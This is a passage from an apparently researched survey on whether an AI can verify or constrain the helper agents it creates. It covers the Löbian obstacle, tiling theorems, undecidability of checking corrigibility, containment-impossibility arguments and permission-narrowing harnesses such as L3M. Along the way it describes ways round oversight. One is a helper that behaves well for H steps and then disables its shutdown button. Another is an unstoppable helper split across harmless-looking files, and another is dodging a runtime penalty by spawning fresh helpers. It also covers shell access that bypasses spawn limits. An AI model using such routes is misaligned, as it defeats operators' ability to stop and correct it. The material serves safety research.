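9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

Nothing in the proof depends on what P is about. The assumption does all the work, at line 6.

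### The obstacle

The warehouse AI's attempt to approve its successor now goes as follows.

1. The AI proves that the successor acts only when T proves the action safe.
2. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it tries to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that the successor could take.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T proves Safe(b).
4. So T would have to prove every available action safe, including driving a forklift into the lunch queue.
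5. If T proved that, its proofs would be worthless. If it doesn't, the AI can't approve the successor this way.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. The AI can accept any proof it has seen, but it can't accept in advance whatever proofs its successor will find. The same argument applies to a perfect copy of the AI, so the successor's greater ability isn't the cause.

One possible repair makes the problem much worse. Suppose the AI requires every action to be "approved" rather than "safe", where an action is approved if it is safe or if T proves that it is approved. The AI can easily prove from this definition that whatever T proves to be approved is approved. This is the assumption in Löb's theorem, so T proves that every action is approved.

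Agents that reason about knowledge and belief have similar trouble. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics, including ones that game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents, become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid this.

### Ways round it, and what they cost

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent with T₁₀ can approve a successor with T₉, which can approve one with T₈. After ten generations, the successor has plain T and can't approve another like itself. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. Logicians can define a system above T₁, T₂ and all the rest, but an agent that uses it still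 has to pick a particular level for its successor, say the millionth, and each later generation must again use a lower level than the one before.

The weaker systems also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones. Every strategy eventually kills every hydra. Standard arithmetic can prove this separately for hydras one branch high, two branches high and so on, but not for all heights at once. Adding the assumption that whatever arithmetic proves is true makes the general proof possible. Agents that drop one such assumption per generation therefore become worse at mathematics.

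Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions in which the line never ends and no agent falls below a fixed strength. One uses an endless series of systems, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each of which contains T and trusts the next. If this trust were unconditional, U₀ could show that U₁ proves everything U₀ proves. Because U₀ trusts U₁'s proofs, it would then trust its own, and by Löb's theorem it would prove everything. The construction prevents this by adding a condition. All possible proofs can be numbered, and Uₙ trusts Uₙ₊₁ only if proof number n isn't a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent can check its own n by calculation, but it can't prove that every check in the series will succeed.

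The drawback of U₀ is that it proves some check must fail, because it can prove that it would be inconsistent if every check succeeded. An agent with U₀ is therefore certain that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

The other construction adds a number k to the language of T without specifying its value. If k is above zero, whatever the system proves about k is true of k − 1. When the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its maker concludes that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Someone outside the system can show that k may be arbitrarily large, so the trust need not run out. The agent never learns whether k is above zero, and it isn't clear what k would represent in a real agent's beliefs.

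The mathematician Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), called these constructions clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor". In his own approach, the new agent may think but not act, so its maker has to accept only particular judgements about particular actions, rather than everything the new agent might conclude. For an AI that modifies itself, Weaver suggests this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The warehouse AI could use such a helper as an adviser, but would still have to approve every decision itself.

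The designers can also take on the hard part. The AI then needs to prove only that its successor's code acts only when T proves the action safe, and that it applies this same rule when creating successors. It doesn't need to prove that the successor will meet the goal. The AI can check the code without assuming that what T proves is true. The designers, who trust T as mathematicians trust their axioms, can then prove the general step of the induction from outside and conclude that every action in every generation is safe.

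The drawback is that every descendant has to keep T for good, even if a better proof system turns up. The designers also need a mathematical description of the warehouse that defines "safe" precisely, and an AI in a real warehouse can't wait for a proof before each turn of a forklift. But the approach does show that the Löbian obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its successors and doesn't rule out an endless line of safe agents.

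### Reasoning with probabilities

An AI that plans with probabilities needs only enough confidence in its successor, not certainty. In 2013 Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, a system that proves "if P has a probability of at least 90%, then P" also proves P. Let P be "0 = 1" again. The system can prove that 0 isn't 1, so it can also prove that "0 = 1" has a probability below 90%. The "if" part is then provably false, so the whole sentence is provably true. If the probabilistic theorem held, the system would also prove that 0 = 1, contradicting what it has already proved. An ordinary proof system can't prove the corresponding "if" part false, because it would have to prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

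The original proof breaks down at line 4, where T proves that it proves L. A system that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities can't know those probabilities exactly. If it did, it couldn't consistently assign a probability to "this sentence has a probability below 30%", which is true if the system gives it 29% and false if the system gives it 30%. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the system should know its own probabilities only to within a margin, which can be arbitrarily small but not zero. With that margin, the threshold in line 6 differs slightly from the one in L, so line 7 doesn't follow.

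Armstrong had removed an obstacle but hadn't shown that any agent trusts its successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) aim to provide positive results, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it doesn't prefer to. An agent's properties tile if the agent trusts its later selves in this sense. This condition is weaker than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, because an agent with no preference either way meets it but might still make the change.

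### A decision rule that leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Roughly, such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

The standard illustration is a bet with a being that can predict the agent perfectly. The being tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and considers only what it can still gain will refuse to pay. Before the toss, though, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary agent that saw this bet coming would therefore rewrite itself to pay, so its decision rule doesn't tile. An updateless agent would already pay, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

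Demski and colleagues turn this into theorems. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to something it may observe later. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it came to behave that way. Under that assumption, any policy that involves self-modification can be replaced by one that produces the same behaviour without it and scores just as well. An agent that picks its entire policy in one calculation therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

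They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled every response in advance isn't trusting anything. An earlier version of Dai's rule chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can lead the agent to a worse outcome. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory in between, and tells it which round it is in. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5 and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it will press red in the other round, red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2, so it presses red. Yet given the chance, it would rewrite itself to press green both times.

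A theorem for this version therefore has to rule out such traps. One of their results does so by assuming outright that the agent has no coordination problems with itself, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". Their main result uses more detailed assumptions. Suppose the warehouse AI is considering a patch today that will make it use the north gate if tomorrow is icy. The assumptions are:

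- **Limited Self-Modification.** A patch fixes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force further patches.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Installing the patch is worth exactly as much as pretending to install it and then using the north gate on ice anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The AI expects the response that comes out of its own calculation of the best pair of actions to be at least as good as the best pair it could name.
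- **Action Coordination.** The AI is certain that the best response to ice, considered alone, is also the best one to combine with today's best action.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The AI is certain that it will follow the updateless rule tomorrow, although it needn't know which gate the rule will pick.

The proof starts with fairness, which implies that the patch is worth the same as an ordinary action today combined with the north gate tomorrow. That combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action today combined with the best response to ice. The next two assumptions imply that this second combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action today combined with whatever the rule picks tomorrow. The AI already knows it will do whatever the rule picks, so the patch is never better than the best ordinary action.

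This meets the Vingean principle, at least formally, because the AI trusts a choice that it can't predict. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a demanding condition, because the AI must know how good tomorrow's choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens when the AI's estimate is slightly off. The error carries through the proof without growing. If the best response to ice is worth 10 and the AI expects its future self to achieve only 9.5, a patch can look better than no patch by up to 0.5. To remove the incentive to patch, the error has to shrink to zero for every possible patch at once as the AI learns. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts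 a limit of this kind from the start, and replaces full certification of a successor with approximate trust over a bounded period.

The theorems also assume that the agent can reason about its own probabilities without difficulty. Christiano's framework would make that assumption rigorous, but no computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues would rather build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. An agent that uses it starts with almost arbitrary beliefs and improves them by thinking. This is awkward for an updateless agent because it keeps asking what it would have committed to at the start, when it held those arbitrary beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some extra conditions would solve the problem, but they have no proof.

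### What tiles, and whether safety does

The updateless decision rule is the property that tiles in these theorems. Demski and colleagues give avoiding catastrophic harm as one reason to study tiling, but their results include no safety constraint. They don't think it generally plausible that a desirable property tiles by itself, because every other property the argument relies on has to tile too.

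Whether a constraint would survive depends on where the designers put it. Suppose the AI's utility function counts deliveries, and a separate filter overrides its decisions when someone presses the shutdown button. The AI then no longer follows the updateless rule in every situation, so the theorem doesn't apply. The AI would also gain, by its own utility function, from removing the filter. If the designers instead write the constraint into the utility function, the theorem implies that the AI has no reason to remove it, or to correct any mistake they made in writing it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* has a related result, in which the true score falls because a proxy differs from the real objective, even though no agent modifies its goals.

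The theorem provides no assurance about the second program on the rented server. The patches it considers change only the AI's own later responses, so starting a separate helper counts as an ordinary action. Under the theorem, no patch beats the best ordinary action, but that action may be to build a helper without a stop function. The theorem also doesn't cover a more capable successor, since tomorrow's AI follows the same rule from the same starting beliefs as today's.

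Demski and colleagues hope to extend the approach to trust between separate agents, including people. By their definition, people would trust an AI if they had no reason to wish it were different. A corrigible AI would be one that trusts its operators enough not to interfere when they want to change it. They say that tiling theorems are still far from providing significant practical advice.

### When one parent creates a child

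In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) proves that, for certain idealised agents, a measure of mathematical knowledge is lower in the child than in the parent whenever one parent alone creates a child. This limit resembles the line of weakening proof systems. The title refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and to a biological law that no line of organisms can fertilise itself forever without occasionally crossing with another individual.

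The measure uses computer programs that print other programs. A program qualifies if everything it prints also qualifies. Its size is the smallest ordinal larger than the sizes of all the programs it prints. Ordinals are numbers that continue past the whole numbers.

| Program | Size |
|---|---|
| Stops at once and prints nothing | 0 |
| Prints the program above | 1 |
| Prints programs of size 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever | ω, the first infinite ordinal |
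| Prints the program of size ω | ω + 1 |

An agent's score is the smallest ordinal larger than the size of every program that it knows to qualify. Alexander argues that a high score takes creativity and pattern recognition, because the agent must keep inventing new ways to describe large ordinals. He accepts that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the score than "intelligence".

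Suppose a parent knows its child's source code and knows that the child is truthful, meaning that everything the child knows is true. Without running the child, the parent can put the child's code into a larger program that prints every qualifying program the child would ever list. Because the parent knows the child is truthful, it knows that everything on the list qualifies, and therefore that the new program qualifies too. The size of this program equals the child's score. The parent's score must be larger than the size of any program it knows to qualify, so it is larger than the child's. If the child scores ω, for example, the parent scores at least ω + 1.

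Ordinal scores can't keep falling for ever, so truthful agents can't form an endless line in which each creates the next alone and knows that agent's code and that it is truthful. But a parent that scores ω can have a child that scores a million, and a million more generations can follow. Despite their lower scores, the children may be faster than their parents and better at solving practical problems.

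For the theorem, Alexander assumes that a parent that creates a child alone knows the child's code, and that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. A developer who trains a large neural network has its weights but can deduce very little from them. The theorem also requires the parent to know that the child is truthful. An AI that prints a perfect copy of itself doesn't know this about the copy, because it would then know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which a version of Gödel's theorem rules out for agents of this kind.

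Two parents can avoid the limit if each writes part of the child's code and keeps it secret from the other. Neither then knows the whole code, but both can trust the child if they trust each other. However, if a single grandparent created both parents and can infer the child's code and truthfulness, the child still scores below the grandparent.

Alexander suggests that people who worry about losing control could build only one AGI, since the theorem would then limit how far it could reproduce. That would be a weak safeguard, because the line of descendants could still be enormously long and nothing in the theorem stops an AGI from creating children whose truthfulness it can't establish.

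For the same reason, the theorem doesn't prove that safe creation is impossible. It proves that a lone parent which knows its child's code can't also know that the child is truthful, unless the child scores lower. A child with a lower score may still be safe and useful. The parent may also be able to establish what matters for safety without knowing that all the child's beliefs are true. For example, to find out whether a new delivery program stops when the operator presses the button, the warehouse AI may need only to check the code that handles the button and confirm that nothing else can override it.

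## What undecidability results rule out

The warehouse AI may be able to check how one delivery program handles its shutdown button. An inspector that could tell whether any given program will ever misbehave would be far more useful, but a theorem from the 1930s rules one out. Several researchers have concluded from this theorem that nobody can fully control advanced AI, though most of their conclusions go further than the theorem does.

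### Turning any program into an agent

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this in every case. Suppose a procedure H could. A programmer could then write a program that applies H to its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. The program loops for ever if H predicts that it will finish, and finishes if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong about this program either way, so no such H exists.

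In 1953 H. G. Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This covers whether a program ever prints the letter X or takes an action outside an allowed set. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as its length or whether a valid proof is attached.

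Nayebi applies this to created agents because an attacker might overwrite the values that his assistants pass on, and someone would then have to judge an agent of unknown design. His Proposition 4 concerns a set called EVERBAD. It contains every pair of an agent and an environment in which the agent has more than zero probability of ever violating corrigibility. He proves that no procedure that always finishes can decide which pairs belong to the set:

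1. Suppose a procedure V could decide it.
2. Take any program P, and build an agent that takes one forbidden action if P finishes and otherwise does nothing.
3. Put this agent in an environment where nothing else happens.
4. The agent misbehaves exactly when P finishes, so V's verdict on the agent also settles whether P finishes.
5. V would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

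For example, suppose P tests the even numbers above 2 one at a time and finishes if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The agent then disables its shutdown button if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. An inspector that could judge every agent would have to settle the conjecture, along with every other question that a search of this kind could answer. The environment in the proof is empty, so designers can't avoid the result by keeping the AI in simple surroundings and would have to restrict the agents instead.

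Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is solvable for them. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) grant this but point out that it helps very little. A computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and checking them all would take a much larger computer.

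Nayebi's Corollary 1 extends the result to inspectors that have help, such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a judge. He treats the help as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can consult, and no inspector with a given oracle can judge every agent that has the same oracle. For the basic forms of debate, this adds nothing to Proposition 4, because according to his analysis an ordinary program can check their transcripts. He also classifies the problem the wrong way round, since the formula in his proof describes the agents that never misbehave. The problem is still undecidable, but the direction matters in practice because simulating every possible run of a bad agent will eventually reveal the misbehaviour, while no amount of observation can confirm that an arbitrary agent is safe.

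### Refusing what comes without a proof

Suppose the warehouse AI has to inspect every candidate helper before running it. Proposition 4 implies that no inspector can always finish while also approving every safe candidate and refusing every unsafe one. The designers have to drop a requirement, and the obvious one to drop is approving every safe candidate. The AI would then run only helpers that come with a proof of their safety.

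Here is how the rule treats three candidates, all of which schedule deliveries and have no command for starting other programs.

| Candidate | How it handles the button | What anyone can prove | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Checks it before every dispatch | It stops after a press | Run |
| B | Skips the check on 1 January | It ignores a press on 1 January | Refuse |
| C | Tests one even number per dispatch, and stops checking the button if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture | Nothing either way so far | Refuse |

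If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the AI has refused a safe helper, but the loss is trivial here because deleting the number test turns C into A.

Any inspector that always finishes and never approves an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones. We can show this with Turing's trick, using a candidate that contains a copy of the inspector, applies it to the candidate's own code, and disables the button only if the inspector approves. Approval would make this candidate unsafe, so the inspector has to refuse it. The candidate then never disables its button and is therefore safe.

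Proving the claim that such a design exists takes only one design with a proof, and Proposition 4 does not rule that out. But an inspector that refuses every helper also never approves an unsafe one, so the rule is useful only if people or machines can write proofs for helpers worth having.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that an AI can be restricted to creating agents that provably meet set constraints. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. The software comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the software runs. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes little computation. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the new agent and the proof, since a correct checker won't accept a proof of a false claim, however intelligent the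 AI is.

The specification can cover inheritance by requiring the helper to stop on request and to start other programs only through the same checker, with the same specification. Both requirements concern the code of a single program, and together they supply the inductive step of a proof over generations. The checker also has to cover every computer the helper could use, or the helper could start an unchecked program elsewhere. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the check into hardware under a global standard, so that powerful chips run only code that comes with a proof.

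Someone still has to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave this to people, with help from AI, and suggest starting with simple requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Stopping when someone presses a button is roughly that kind of requirement, but never manipulating the operator is much harder to define.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect the inner workings of neural networks to be too messy to verify easily. They propose having AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that comes with a proof. People have verified substantial programs before, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the work as a gargantuan effort. If the warehouse needs a helper that understands spoken instructions, and only a neural network can do this well, the rule leaves the warehouse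 without one until somebody can translate the network into code with a proof.

Melo and colleagues describe a way to use a network without proving anything about how it works. A separate judge program checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. This works for every network that always finishes, as long as the judge also always finishes and applies the right standard.

The guarantee weakens when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent, because the judge approves each output separately and doesn't assess their combined effect. An AI could write an unstoppable helper in ten files, each harmless on its own. To catch this, the judge would have to assess the assembled program, which brings back the inspector's problem. The judge could again refuse any program that lacks a proof.

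### A check that covers a fixed number of steps

Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to a class of agents they can verify, and would rather limit how far ahead the inspector looks. In Proposition 5, he claims that a fast randomised procedure can recognise agents of any design that have exactly zero probability of misbehaving within a fixed number of steps, H. The procedure would also protect the privacy of the data involved.

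A fixed horizon of H steps makes some questions decidable. If an agent can receive only finitely many inputs and make only finitely many random choices in those steps, an inspector could try every combination. This would be slow, because each extra bit of input or randomness doubles the number of combinations.

Nayebi's procedure therefore samples many simulated runs of the agent and scores each as 1 if the agent misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. It adds random noise to each score for privacy and declares the agent safe if the average is below ¼.

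A helper that disables its button in one run out of ten would average about 0.1 and normally pass. A lower threshold would catch this helper, but sampling can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one at any threshold. A helper that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of showing no fault in 1,000 runs. Creating 1,000 helpers requires a much lower rate, about one in 100,000, and an inspector would need about 300,000 faultless runs to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

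These figures leave out the noise that Nayebi's proof adds to each score. With that noise, detecting a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take roughly 8 million runs, even at the weakest privacy setting the proposition allows.

The proposition as stated is probably false, and a cleverer test is unlikely to change that. Consider a helper that guesses a random answer to a difficult scheduling puzzle and disables its button only if the guess is correct. Its probability of misbehaving is zero if the puzzle has no solution and positive, though perhaps tiny, if it has one. A fast procedure that could tell these cases apart could also determine whether a solution exists for any puzzle whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast procedure can do this. With enough runs, however, sampling can tell an agent that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves half the time.

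A fixed horizon also leaves out whatever happens later. In the simplest case, a helper behaves well for H steps and disables its button on the next one. Created agents add a further problem, because Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every agent an assistant starts to stay corrigible "at all future rounds".

Suppose a candidate's first action is to start the agent from Proposition 4, which misbehaves exactly when program P finishes. Whether that action violates the definition depends on whether P ever finishes, so the inspector would have to solve the halting problem to judge a single step. If the inspector counts only misbehaviour within H steps, it can approve a candidate that starts a dangerous helper at step H and leaves it running.

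The designers could close this gap by ensuring that nothing runs past the horizon. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that always halt, for instance with a counter that ends each run after a set number of steps. If each helper received only the steps its maker had left, a candidate with 1,000 steps and all its descendants would stop within 1,000 steps, so a 1,000-step horizon would cover them all.

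Melo and colleagues also suggest putting the limit into the agent's utility function, as a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. As is usual with limits that apply to one agent, the AI could get around this one by handing its work to a new helper whose running time starts at zero.

### The case for impossibility

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) give a proof much like Nayebi's in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans if the computation finishes. A method that could always decide whether such a program will harm humans would solve the halting problem. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

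They anticipate the reply that people can verify restricted kinds of program. Verification works for train scheduling, they say, but a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't operate under such restrictions. This may be their best argument, since a safe design that can't do the work fails the performance clause. But their claim about what useful machines need is a judgement that the proof doesn't establish.

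The proof also depends on a strict definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes stops a harmless action doesn't qualify, though most designers would accept one.

Some facts about a machine can be proved even if it can run any program. For example, it can't print in red if its printer has no red ink. Guaranteeing that a machine won't harm humans is much harder, because ordinary actions can combine to cause harm. Guaranteeing that it will stop when someone presses a button is harder than the printer case but easier than ruling out harm. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people already run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are safe for practical purposes, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

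Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version of this argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*. They argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment is unattainable for any sufficiently general AI. They add that a central controller wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be another agent. Instead, they propose relying on a variety of AIs with different aims that keep one another in check.

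In the experiments, language models debated ten ethical topics while some participants tried to change the others' opinions. Openly available models shifted their positions more often than proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily models influence one another, but it doesn't show that a mixture of models would restrain a dangerous one. The theoretical argument concerns perfect alignment and full control, whereas a proof that one particular helper obeys its button would need to establish much less.

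In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people who believe AI can be controlled should have to prove it. He says computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before trying to solve it, but nobody has done this for AI control. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also cover easier cases. He cites Gans's observation that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces a control problem of its own. Because failure could mean extinction, he doesn't consider partial safety enough. His survey with Brcic, which Melo and colleagues cite, collects further impossibility results about arbitrary AI systems.

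Yampolskiy himself quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Yampolskiy accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is verifiable and fully controllable. This refutes the claim for AI in general but isn't evidence either way about powerful AI. No one has produced a design that is both capable and proven safe, or proved that none can exist.

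Yampolskiy focuses on the worst case, a self-improving superintelligence. A way to control one would presumably also work for the warehouse AI and its helpers, but the warehouse AI might be controllable even if a superintelligence is not. His argument is strongest against the hope that a proof about modest helpers will extend to whatever those helpers eventually build.

Some internet forum users go further and argue that nobody can guarantee even an acceptably low risk of catastrophe over the long term. In their view, controlling an AI's effects means detecting them, predicting where they lead and correcting them, and each step is incomplete. They also argue that an AI that maintains and replaces its own parts will gradually change, and that variants that happen to promote their own survival will become more common. Checks remove only the harmful variants they can detect, so the others remain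 after many generations.

A critic replied that a sufficiently capable AI with good values would notice this process and prevent it. The answer was that no AI can model all its own effects on the world, so it couldn't be sure of preventing it. Neither side offered a formal model, and the argument doesn't show that incomplete control leads inevitably to disaster, since people keep the risk low in many things they control only partly.

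Selection is a serious concern for an AI that tries many candidate helpers. A proof checker is less vulnerable to it than a sampling test, since a candidate can't pass by behaving well during a trial. But the proof covers only the properties in the specification, so selection could still favour helpers that do harm in ways the specification leaves out. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described.

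## Limiting what a created agent may do

A designer can limit what helpers may do, whatever their goals are, instead of proving each helper's code safe. The warehouse AI then has to request each helper from a surrounding program, which rejects any request for a helper with more permissions than the AI already has.

### The narrowing rule

A language model only produces text. The program around it, which engineers call a harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or starting another model. The harness also records what each agent is allowed to do.

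*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of the rule for new helpers. Each agent's grant specifies its purpose and lists the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the places it may send data. The grant also limits how many further generations of helpers can follow. A child's purpose must fall within its parent's, each of its lists may contain only items on the parent's matching list, and its generation limit must be smaller. An agent whose limit is zero can't create helpers.

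This makes induction over generations easy. If the grandchild's list fits inside the child's, and the child's fits inside the parent's, the grandchild's also fits inside the parent's. Other rules for passing permissions around can be much harder to analyse. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a program could ever obtain a particular permission. Designers can still choose rules they can analyse, as they can with programs in general.

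Budgets need a stricter rule than permissions because spending uses them up, whereas ten helpers can all share permission to read the delivery schedule. If the only rule were that no child's budget could exceed its parent's, an AI with 100 units could create ten helpers with 100 units each. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the combined budgets of all children running at the same time not exceed what the parent has left. The harness must also update the account in one indivisible step, so that two simultaneous requests can't claim the same units.

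People also need a way to take permissions back. *AgentCap* (2026) checks the whole chain of grants from the helper up to the first agent, and rejects the helper's grant if anyone has withdrawn a grant above it. Withdrawing one grant therefore disables every helper below it. A disconnected helper may keep acting for a while after a withdrawal, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants for risky permissions.

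Some harnesses already in use restrict child agents less carefully. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examines OpenCode, a harness for coding agents. By default, a child agent in OpenCode can't use the harness's command for creating another agent, but it can run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. It may therefore be able to start other programs without the harness's command.

### A tree of three agents

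In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness from Amazon that applies the narrowing rule and comes with proofs. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that can also be used to state and prove theorems. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each proof. The theorems are about checks in the code that actually runs, and a change that breaks a proved property won't compile.

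L3M measures budgets in calls to a language model. In an invented example, a person gives the warehouse AI a budget of 100 calls.

1. The person also writes the AI's grant, which covers the delivery schedule, a map website, a carrier's website and the right to create helpers.
2. The AI asks for a route planner with the schedule, the map website, the right to create helpers and 40 calls. The harness looks up the AI's grant in its own records, finds that the request fits, and creates the planner.
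3. The planner asks for a map reader with only the map website and 15 calls. The harness checks this against the planner's grant and creates the map reader.

| Agent | Schedule | Map website | Carrier's website | Calls received | Calls lent on | Calls kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | No | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Map reader | No | Yes | No | 15 | 0 | 15 |

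The calls that were kept add up to 100. If the planner had asked for a map reader with access to the carrier's website, the harness would have refused, because the planner doesn't have that access. It would also have refused a request for 50 calls. In both cases, L3M rejects the whole request rather than trimming it to fit.

When a helper starts, the harness creates a token for each permission in its grant. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs needs a matching token. If a web page contains an instruction for the map reader to contact the carrier, the model may try to follow it, but it has no token for the carrier's website. Agents can't edit their own grants because the harness stores them where agents have no access.

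Retiring an agent in L3M also retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest, and deletes their grants so that nothing can run in their place. If the second program in the warehouse had been an L3M helper, retiring the AI would have stopped that program too. The designers can also limit an agent to creating helpers that end when the call that started them returns.

An agent in L3M can also write new tools for itself. The harness loads such a program only after checking it, and gives it only tokens that the agent already holds. The same limits therefore apply whether or not the program counts as an agent. For programs that the harness runs, this removes the need to define "subagent", which a ban on subagents would require.

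### What Lean has checked

Eisenach and colleagues have machine-checked proofs of three claims about grants:

1. A child's grant at creation never exceeds its parent's.
2. Every descendant's grant lies within the grant of the first agent in its tree, once each ancestor's own storage branches and mail permissions are added.
3. No agent issues a grant to itself.

Without the addition, the second claim would be false after one generation, because a child may use its parent's own storage branches, which the parent's written grant doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues include a counterexample.

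The second claim covers every set of records the agents can write. It doesn't cover grants that a person adds later, so an operator could still give the map reader access to the company's bank account. When an agent issues a later grant, the harness checks it against the permissions of the issuing agent, which need not be the recipient's parent. The warehouse AI could therefore give the map reader direct access to the carrier's website, a permission that the planner lacks.

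The budget theorem covers one batch of loans. When a parent lends to several children at once,

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's limit)

For the AI's loan to the planner, this is 40 + 60 ≤ 100. The theorem doesn't cover the return of unused calls. If the map reader uses 10 of its 15 calls and retires, the planner should get 5 back. If a fault in the accounting returned all 15, the planner could keep creating map readers, and the tree would eventually make more than 100 calls even though every batch of loans satisfied the theorem. Nothing suggests that L3M has this fault, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that covering a whole run would take a further proof about later loans and returns.

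These theorems all concern individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that the checks combine to confine an agent. Their argument relies on Lean, Linux, the Git software that stores the records, and a few other programs. It also relies on compile-time checks, not a proof, to keep agents from forging tokens. If a person grants an agent an unrestricted shell, the argument doesn't cover what the agent does with it.

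An earlier paper, *seL4 Enforces Integrity* by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proved that programs running on the seL4 operating system kernel can pass permissions to each other only within the limits of a written policy. The proof applies to the kernel's C code and still holds as programs create and delete objects. The policy must meet certain conditions, and trusted components with enough authority to break it aren't covered and need separate checking.

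### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works on a computer and automatic tests grade the result. They compared L3M to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, with its permission checks switched off. Every agent used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task.

| Harness | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
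|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% |

Without a shell, every tool either has effects that L3M can undo or has a token that limits in advance what it can reach. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that these tools do about two thirds of what the shell does. Counting successful attempts instead of tasks gives 18 without the shell and 34 with it, which is closer to half. The benefit of agent-written tools was one extra task. The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret, because nobody had tuned L3M for this kind of work and Claude Code's shell could reach the network.

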